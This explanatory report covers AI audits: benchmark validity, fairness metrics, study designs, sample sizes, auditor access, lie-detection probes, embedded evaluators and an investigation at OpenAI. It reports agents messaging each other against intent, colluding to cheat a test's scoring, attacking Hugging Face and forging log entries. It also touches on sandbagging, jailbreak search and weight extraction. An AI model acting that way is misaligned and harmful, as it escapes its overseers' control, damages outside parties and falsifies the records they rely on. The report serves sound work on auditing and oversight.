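Their example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, is closer to a failure of ecological validity. Contestants may not use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Numbers outside the exam are seldom so convenient, and an AIME score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models have had difficulty with. A model with a calculator might handle them well, but the score would not show that either.

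Such weaknesses are common. Fewer than 10 percent of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31 percent of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

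The auditor in the invented case has the same difficulty with the word "harmful". If the marking software counts only answers that contain working attack code, the failure rate may be exact, but a regulator worried about step-by-step advice to beginners would need a different number.

### How a fairness metric can be exact and miss the harm

Discrimination seems easier to measure, because an auditor can count outcomes for different groups. Suppose an employer's AI system shortlists 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants. The rates are equal, and there is no sampling error because the auditor counted everyone.

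Now suppose that 400 of the women and 200 of the men are qualified for the job, and that the system shortlists only qualified people. It shortlists every qualified man but only half of the qualified women. A system that gave all qualified applicants the same chance would shortlist twice as many women as men and fail the first test. Both metrics are exact, but collecting more data won't show which one captures unfairness, so someone has to choose between them and defend the choice.

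A system can also select men and women at the same rate, and young and old people at the same rate, but still disadvantage a subgroup such as older women. For example, the system might shortlist 30 of 100 younger women, 10 of 100 older women, 10 of 100 younger men and 30 of 100 older men. The rate is 20 percent for women, men, the young and the old, but older women are shortlisted a third as often as younger women. An auditor who compares the sexes and then the age groups would find no difference. Checking every combination takes many more test cases, and the number depends partly on the auditor's access to the model.

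Even the right metric for the shortlist may miss harm that occurs outside the system the auditor tested. Managers may overrule the system more often when it recommends women, or people may stop applying because they have heard that a machine will judge them. Reuel and colleagues warn that simple technical proxies for fairness do not adequately measure how AI affects different communities.

### Five ways to study effects on people

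To measure an effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe the latter directly, and the main study designs differ in whether and how they estimate it.

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with volunteers before release | Whether access to the model changes what people do or believe over hours or weeks | Artificial tasks, unusual volunteers, no slow effects |
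| Randomised trial in real use | The average effect on the people who take part | People refuse to go without AI, or use it anyway |
| Comparison over time or between groups | Effects on whole schools, firms or regions | Something else may have changed too |
| Analysis of usage logs | What users ask for, and how often | No record of non-users or of what users did next |
| Survey | Experiences and opinions that leave no other trace | People misjudge what they would have done without AI |

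Randomisation separates the effect of a system from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. If researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot, the two groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the chatbot.

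When researchers cannot randomise who uses an AI system, they often compare how outcomes change for users and non-users. If test scores fell by three points in schools that adopted an AI tutor and by one point in schools that did not, the tutor's estimated effect is a loss of two points. This estimate is right only if scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tutor. If struggling schools were more likely to adopt it, their scores might have fallen further than those of other schools even without it.

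Trials with volunteers best suit an audit before release, because they need neither a public product nor a long wait. For example, researchers can give half of a group of beginners access to a model and the other half only a search engine, then see whether those with the model get further with a dangerous task. Reuel and colleagues consider such experiments valuable for understanding how much a model increases what people can do, but note that their cost makes them uncommon.

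### What people report and what trials measure

Productivity research offers the clearest comparison between measured effects and people's own estimates. METR (2026) describes two randomised trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

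That trial was small, and the AI tools it used are now old. METR began a second one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

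METR does not trust these results, mainly because the study missed some programmers and tasks. Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to decline. Those who stayed sometimes ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimate.

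The same problem would affect a trial measuring harm. The people most attached to a chatbot are presumably the least willing to give it up for a month, so a study of emotional dependence could lose the users who matter most to the result. The problem gets worse as a technology spreads, because fewer people are willing to be in the comparison group. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay. It could also assign each programmer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. That would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

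Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting a comparison group by asking people to imagine one. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as making an attractive dashboard for a minor dataset. The typical respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial found a slowdown at about that time, but it studied different people and measured speed instead of value.

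METR has several reasons to doubt the higher figures. Its own employees, who know about the earlier overestimate, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions, and METR concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Still, wishful thinking doesn't explain the whole gap between surveys and trials, since most of the relevant surveys are more recent than most of the trials and the tools improved in between.

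The same problem could affect larger studies that rely on people's own estimates of the time they save. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists save nearly seven hours a week with AI, based on a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The study had no comparison group working without AI, and many of its authors work for Google, which sells AI. If these scientists misjudge their savings as badly as the programmers did, the true figure could be zero or negative, though nobody has shown that they do. Their answers about bottlenecks seem more informative. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble, so saving time at one stage may not lead to more discoveries.

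A survey of 6,000 office workers suggests that some of the gains to individuals are similarly lost before they reach the organisation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), respondents in three countries said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking and fixing its output. Three quarters reported being more productive, but only 13 percent of organisations reported significant business gains. These figures are also self-reported, and the AI company Glean sponsors the institute that did the research. Even so, they show why an auditor should check whether a study measures gains to workers or to their organisations.

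Usage logs record how people use AI without relying on their memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and scientists who sign up for such a plan are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. The logs also can't show whether a scientist checked an answer in the laboratory or whether the resulting paper was any better. Outsiders need ways to study such records without exposing private conversations.

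### How many people a study needs

An audit before release often lasts days or weeks, which can be too short to detect small or slow effects on people. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's users become emotionally dependent on it within three months, and an auditor wants to know whether a new version raises that to 6 percent. The auditor would randomly assign people to the old or new version and count the cases in each group.

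The number of people depends on two conventional choices. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference when there is none. They also usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

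where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, this gives 7.84 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 8,150 people per group and 16,300 in all. If each participant received $50, the payments alone would come to about $815,000, which is more than Brundage's group estimated for an entire audit at the lowest assurance level.

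The difference is squared in the denominator, so small effects take very large samples to detect. A harm that rises from 1 in 1,000 users to 1.2 in 1,000 has also grown by a fifth, but detecting it takes about 430,000 people per group. The sample must be larger still if the auditor has to randomise whole schools instead of individuals, because pupils at one school resemble each other. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the design effect from the previous section is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. The study of dependence would then need some 24,000 pupils per group.

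Suppose the auditor can afford 500 people per group. At the usual statistical power, the smallest increase in dependence the study could reliably detect would be from 5 percent to about 9.6 percent, nearly a doubling. If exactly 5 percent became dependent in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points. The auditor could then accurately report "no significant effect" even though the new version might have increased the number of dependent people by half. Among 100 million users, an increase of one percentage point would mean a million more dependent people.

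More money would not let a short audit measure slow effects. If dependence takes three months to develop, nobody can observe it in a two-week audit, however many people take part. An auditor can study early signs, such as how often users choose the chatbot over a friend in the first week, but someone then has to show that those signs predict the later harm. A short trial before release is best suited to large, quick effects, such as whether one conversation changes an opinion or whether a beginner can finish a task they could not do before.

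### What developers and outsiders publish

Developers could at least publish what they already know. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined how much developers do publish. As part of the EvalEval coalition of AI evaluation researchers, they read 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each subject 0 if the report left it out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little context, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

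The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside studies averaged 2.64. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, but they counted developers' reports whether or not they contained such evaluations. The developers' low score is more informative than the gap, because it means the typical entry was a vague mention or nothing. Only 8 percent of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

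Reporting has also declined in places. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Detail on environmental costs fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, though some developers had reported these costs before and so evidently knew how. The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies report nothing about the environment because it "has become a touchy subject". Another said that companies tend to run evaluations if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent coverage, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputation.

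Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. They can test a public model for bias, but they can't work out how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned unless the developer discloses the underlying facts. They also concentrate on famous models, mostly American and Chinese, and leave many others almost unexamined.

Even full marks on this scale would not show how a model affects society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored whether reports existed and how detailed they were, not how good the tests were. They also deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust, inequality or employment, because measuring these requires knowledge of the setting that the developer of a general-purpose model often lacks.

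### Certify or monitor?

It is debatable whether an auditor can certify a model's effects on society at all. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover what they call emergent social phenomena, including emotional dependence on AI, psychosis that AI causes or encourages, and help with self-harm. They include only harm that can be linked directly to something the company did or failed to do, which excludes broader changes such as economic transformation or the gradual loss of skills as people leave analysis to machines. They do not object to audits of these broader changes, but they did not design their scheme for them.

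This line is workable for assigning responsibility, but the effects it includes can still be hard to measure. If a chatbot flatters a distressed user who then stops seeing friends, the company's design choices may have contributed, but so may other events in the user's life, such as a recent divorce. An auditor can check whether the company tests for flattery, reads complaints and acts on them. These checks can establish that the company behaves responsibly, but not that its product leaves people no worse off.

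The main argument for certification is that developers are more likely to study harm if somebody will refuse to sign a report that ignores it. The interviews in the EvalEval study support this. Laws so far create little of this pressure. In the comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the California and New York safety laws omit emergent social phenomena, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers them only in part.

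The argument against measuring a model's effect on society at release is that the effect does not exist yet. It develops over months as millions of people use the model, while the model, its users and rival products keep changing. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

An auditor could reasonably certify narrower things, such as the result of a particular trial, with its confidence interval, or the existence of a working monitoring system. The rest would have to be measured after release, when sample size is no longer the main constraint. If the developer gave the new version to a random million users, kept another million on the old one, and could observe the outcome for everyone, the uncertainty about a difference in dependence would shrink to about 0.06 percentage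 points. However, dependence would probably have to be measured by questionnaire. A 2 percent response rate would still leave 20,000 people per group, which is a large enough sample, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and the new version may itself change who answers. The developer would also hold all the data, so the auditor would need to fix the questions and the analysis in advance and check that nobody changed them.

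Such a trial also exposes people to the harm it is supposed to detect. If the new version really raised dependence from 5 to 6 percent, about 10,000 of the million users on it would become dependent as a result. The auditor and developer would have to agree beforehand on how much early evidence of harm would be enough to stop the trial.

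## How much access does an auditor need?

Anyone can type requests into a public product, but an auditor needs the developer's cooperation to follow a million users, or even to repeat a test with the filters off. The developer decides what else an outsider may see, and developers and auditors have argued for years about how much access is enough.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much of this process an auditor can see. They don't cover access to the documents, records and people around the model, which can be just as informative.

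| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could add to an audit of the 1-in-1,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read answers | The failure rate of the product that customers use |
| Interface without filters | Test the model alone | Whether the model refuses or only its filter does |
| Word probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | Harmful answers too rare to turn up in a sample |
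| Activations | Read the numbers that pass between layers | Signs that the model recognised the test |
| Weights | Run the model freely and take it apart | Wordings that get past its refusals |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further | How easily a thief could remove the refusals |
| Documents and code | Read the developer's own tests and plans | Discarded runs and failures the developer already knows about |
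| Logs | Read records of real use | Whether the test requests resemble real ones |
| Staff | Ask questions | Problems the auditor did not know to look for |

A developer can grant some of these kinds of access without the others. For example, it can let an auditor fine-tune a model through an interface without handing over the weights. An auditor who has the weights but no documents might spend weeks finding a fault that the developer already fixed in another model.

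Word probabilities help most with rare failures. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 499 times out of 500, but one time in 500 it begins its answer with "Sure" and gives working attack code. An auditor who sees only answers would have to send the request about 1,500 times to have a 95 percent chance of getting the code at least once. With access to the probabilities, the auditor would see on the first try that "Sure" has a probability of 0.002. This works less well for models that reason at length before they answer, because the first word of the answer then depends on reasoning that differs from run to run.

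Access to a model's weights helps an auditor imitate a determined attacker. Software searching for a wording that gets past the model's refusals can use the weights to calculate how each small change to the request would raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer, then choose the most promising change at each step. Without the weights, it has to search by trial and error.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the best-known case for deeper access. A model's answers can show that a failure exists, but they reveal little about its cause or how many similar failures remain, and an auditor finds only the failures they think to provoke. Later experiments support this, at least for faults that a model hides. In Anthropic's trial with a planted aim, the one team that failed was also the only one limited to sending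 requests. In AISI's sandbagging game, a little extra training brought out abilities that the models had been holding back, and an auditor can't train a model through an ordinary chat window.

### Why developers hold back

Developers worry about trade secrets, their users' privacy and theft. People have used even public interfaces to work out characteristics of a model, extract text from its training data, train rival models on its answers and find wordings that defeat its safeguards.

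A language model's word probabilities can reveal information about its weights. In its last step, the model turns a list of, say, 5,000 internal numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words, by multiplying the list by a fixed table of weights. Every set of scores it can produce is therefore a combination of the same 5,000 patterns. Someone who collects 6,000 full sets of scores will find that only 5,000 are independent, which reveals the width of the model's last layer. The same data also reveal the final table of weights, up to a change of coordinates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) applied this method to commercial models. The table is a very small part of a model, but the attack shows why a developer might refuse even modest grey-box access.

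Deciding how much access to give is harder when an auditor needs the same information a company wants to keep secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that the intellectual property companies consider crucial can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a developer's training method may be its main advantage over rivals and also the only explanation of why its model cheats. Technical methods that let an auditor test a model without seeing the company's secrets would help with some of these conflicts, but an evaluator who needs to understand the training method has to see it.

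### Can more data make up for less access?

Developers and auditors usually negotiate only over access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether an auditor with less access could compensate with more data or more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job in place of a human, and measured how well it did with different combinations of access, data and computing power.

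The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues measured data as the number of queries or transcripts, and compute as the size of the probe, from about 500 adjustable numbers to 200,000. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and drew curves through the combinations that did equally well. An auditor can trade one resource for the other where a curve slopes, but more access adds nothing where the curve runs parallel to the access axis.

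The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data, pushing them towards gaps of different sizes. The probe was trained on 1,155 of these classifiers and then estimated the gaps of others that were not in its training set.

Data and compute mattered more than access here. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor with four queries, two for each group, can directly observe only gaps of 0, 0.5 or 1, and looking inside the model does little to fix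 that.

For the other two tasks, the score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen dishonest response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In the second task, a dishonest developer reported the classifier's result for a different input from the one the auditor sent. The substitute was the most similar input that flipped the answer while keeping the model's confidence about the same. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe scored 0.50 however much data or compute it had. Either answer is plausible, so a probe could detect a wrong one only if it could already predict the classifier's behaviour. Access to raw scores added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer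 added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. With all of this access, the probe averaged about 0.69, which is better than chance but far from reliable. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

The dishonest developer in this experiment faked the input but handed over real activations. A more thorough developer would fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect faking activations to be harder than changing a single answer, but they did not test this. An auditor who receives activations from the developer's own computers therefore can't assume they are real.

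The third task was closest to current concerns about AI. The probe had to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. The transcripts came from four models whose weights anyone can download (from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion weights each). In some transcripts, the model had a hidden instruction to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

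Most of the improvement came from one hidden layer, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Goyal and colleagues call it the first hidden layer because it was the first one given to the probe, but it is the one nearest the output, 97 percent of the way through the model. (In the second task, the useful "first" layer was the one nearest the input.) With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98 with one hidden layer and 0.90 with none, so on average thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer.

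Results varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the exception to the other patterns, since its scores kept improving with deeper layers and more data could make up for layers the auditor couldn't see. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Gemma would have required too little access for Mistral.

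The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With all the data and every layer, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model gives a different answer under pressure than it does in neutral conditions. On these lies, the detectors for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More data usually made the results slightly worse, and for this kind of lie more access did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

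For an auditor, the gap between AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.67 is larger than it looks, because lies may be rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, that the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor accepts false alarms on 1 percent of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would then flag about seven of the ten lies along with 100 honest replies, and a person could review them all in an afternoon. One with an AUROC of 0.67 would flag as many honest replies but catch fewer than one lie on average. The auditor wouldn't know which detector they had, because nobody can train one on every kind of lie a new model might tell.

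These numbers are a poor basis for rules. In two of the three tasks, the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, and the probe was trained on about a thousand similar models with known answers. No auditor of a commercial model has such a training set. The third task used real language models, but with benchmark transcripts and a single audit question. Some of the published charts also show the best of the 64 runs as measured on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they typically are. However, a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments did not test access to weights, fine-tuning, documents or logs, so the finding that more access soon stops helping applies only to extra layers.

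Still, the access an auditor needs does seem to depend on the claim. The invented developer's claim is about how often certain answers appear, so it resembles the fairness gap. An auditor who can switch off the filter and send another 20,000 well-chosen requests will probably learn more about that claim than one who gets activations for the first 3,000. If the developer also claimed that the model never hides its intentions, requests alone might not be enough, however many the auditor sent.

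### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how access terms work in practice. In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They began working together to cheat the test's scoring system. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

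OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also set the dates under investigation and could redact any non-public information.

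The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators could query only one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The other 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. The investigators could therefore read what the main model had done, but they couldn't rerun it with a different task or a clearer warning to see what would change. The agreement also did not cover questions about its training, whether it would do worse things in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

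Time limited the investigators as much as access did. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would have finished about three of the 1,300 in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at the lowest assurance level to cost an amount in that range.

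The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk called them "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they saw no case of it.

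An auditor who receives records from a developer needs to check whether any are missing. To do this, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and a little over 90 percent of the activity. They could not check the integrity of the records as thoroughly. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had planted false entries that showed a different command from the one that ran. All of these were obvious small tests, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find.

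OpenAI used its right to redact. Among other things, it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. Such a statement helps readers judge how much the redactions matter without revealing what was removed.

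The investigators thanked OpenAI's staff for their openness and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, disagreed, saying a truly independent investigation was impossible on OpenAI's terms. According to Fortune (2026), he compared it to a plane crash inquiry that starts after someone has destroyed the wreckage and gives investigators only days to do the reading.

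Wildeford's comparison fits some of the facts better than others. The investigators lacked the main model, but they had most of the relevant records, which is more than the image of destroyed wreckage suggests. The planned two-day visit was too short. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and each return substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the public would have received a less accurate account.

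The strongest part of the criticism is about scope. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into the company's systems continued after the last date under investigation. The agreement covered neither. The report is therefore good evidence about one week in July but offers hardly any about whether OpenAI had its models under control that summer. The investigators aren't at fault for this, but a reader who knew only that outsiders had investigated the incident could easily assume they had covered the earlier message board use and the later intrusion too.

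### Evaluators inside the company

After the incident, the leading developers proposed giving outside evaluators more access than a short visit allows. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

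Embedding evaluators at an AI company makes it less risky for the company to show them a model's weights, because the weights stay on site. It also lets evaluators follow the model through months of training, instead of first seeing it days before release, and ask the people who built it what they are worried about.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator while it was still deciding what evaluators could see and how they would report. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, these organisations can get source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and versions of models from different stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

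The four have different jobs. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests in the six-week project described earlier. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to find and fix problems during training. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes it partly a consultant. If it later evaluated a model it had helped to fix, it would be evaluating its own work, which California's new law will forbid registered auditors to do.

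These arrangements give assessors less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that staff are valuable because they point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

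Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but these points come from the terms that OpenAI and its assessors published. Mowshowitz's judgement seems about right. He welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but finds that it does not keep Altman's promise.

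### What an evaluator gives up for depth

An evaluator who works inside a company for months depends on it more than an outsider with a public account does, because the company chooses the evaluator, approves the staff, answers requests for data and decides whether to renew the arrangement. This dependence strengthens what METR's Rif Saurous described to California's senators as a soft pressure to stay on good terms.

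Assessors can also depend on developers financially. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small organisations, for which one developer's fees can be a large share of income. Some of their staff come from AI companies and still own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing, where such incentives tend to shift findings in management's favour without outright fraud. Their extreme case is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

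METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by taking no payment for these assessments. But someone has to pay their researchers, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the September pledges left open who would fund evaluators. Unpaid evaluators also need the company's permission to come back. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are meant to address the problem of future jobs more than this one.

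Protecting secrets can make evaluators less independent. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Both are understandable precautions against leaks, but few employees would speak frankly about a safety problem with a colleague in the room. A ban on working elsewhere would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and remove the chance to notice that one developer's safeguards are much weaker than another's.

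Employees may also have their own reasons to keep quiet, and access to staff is of little use to an auditor if they are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

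Control over publication matters most to anyone relying on the result. Amodei and Altman both said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

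A company's power to approve reports is more dangerous than its power to redact them, because readers never see a report that the company blocks. If a developer had ten evaluators and published only the eight favourable reports, the overall picture would be false even if all eight were honest. Redaction is less harmful, provided that it comes with a public notice written by the evaluator. A public register of every assessment started, including those that never lead to a report, would solve much of the remaining problem while revealing little confidential information.

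Embedded evaluators and outsiders can also make up for each other's weaknesses. For the 1-in-1,000 claim, an embedded evaluator could test the model with its filter off, look for discarded runs and compare the test requests with real ones. Several independent outside teams could then send their own requests to the public product. They couldn't confirm the claim about the model itself, but if they found harmful answers at five times the rate the embedded evaluator had reported for the unfiltered model, a verifier would know that something was wrong with the report, the requests or the version on sale. This check requires no access to confidential information, only enough requests and the developer's agreement not to close the testers' accounts.

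## How can a model be tested when neither side will reveal its secrets?

When an auditor tests a model through a public product, the developer can see the test requests because they arrive on its servers in readable form. The developer could then spoil the test by training its next model on the requests, either on purpose or by reusing unchecked logs. If the requests describe real weaknesses in hospital networks, a leak could also help criminals. The auditor could avoid both risks by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights and trust the auditor to keep them safe.

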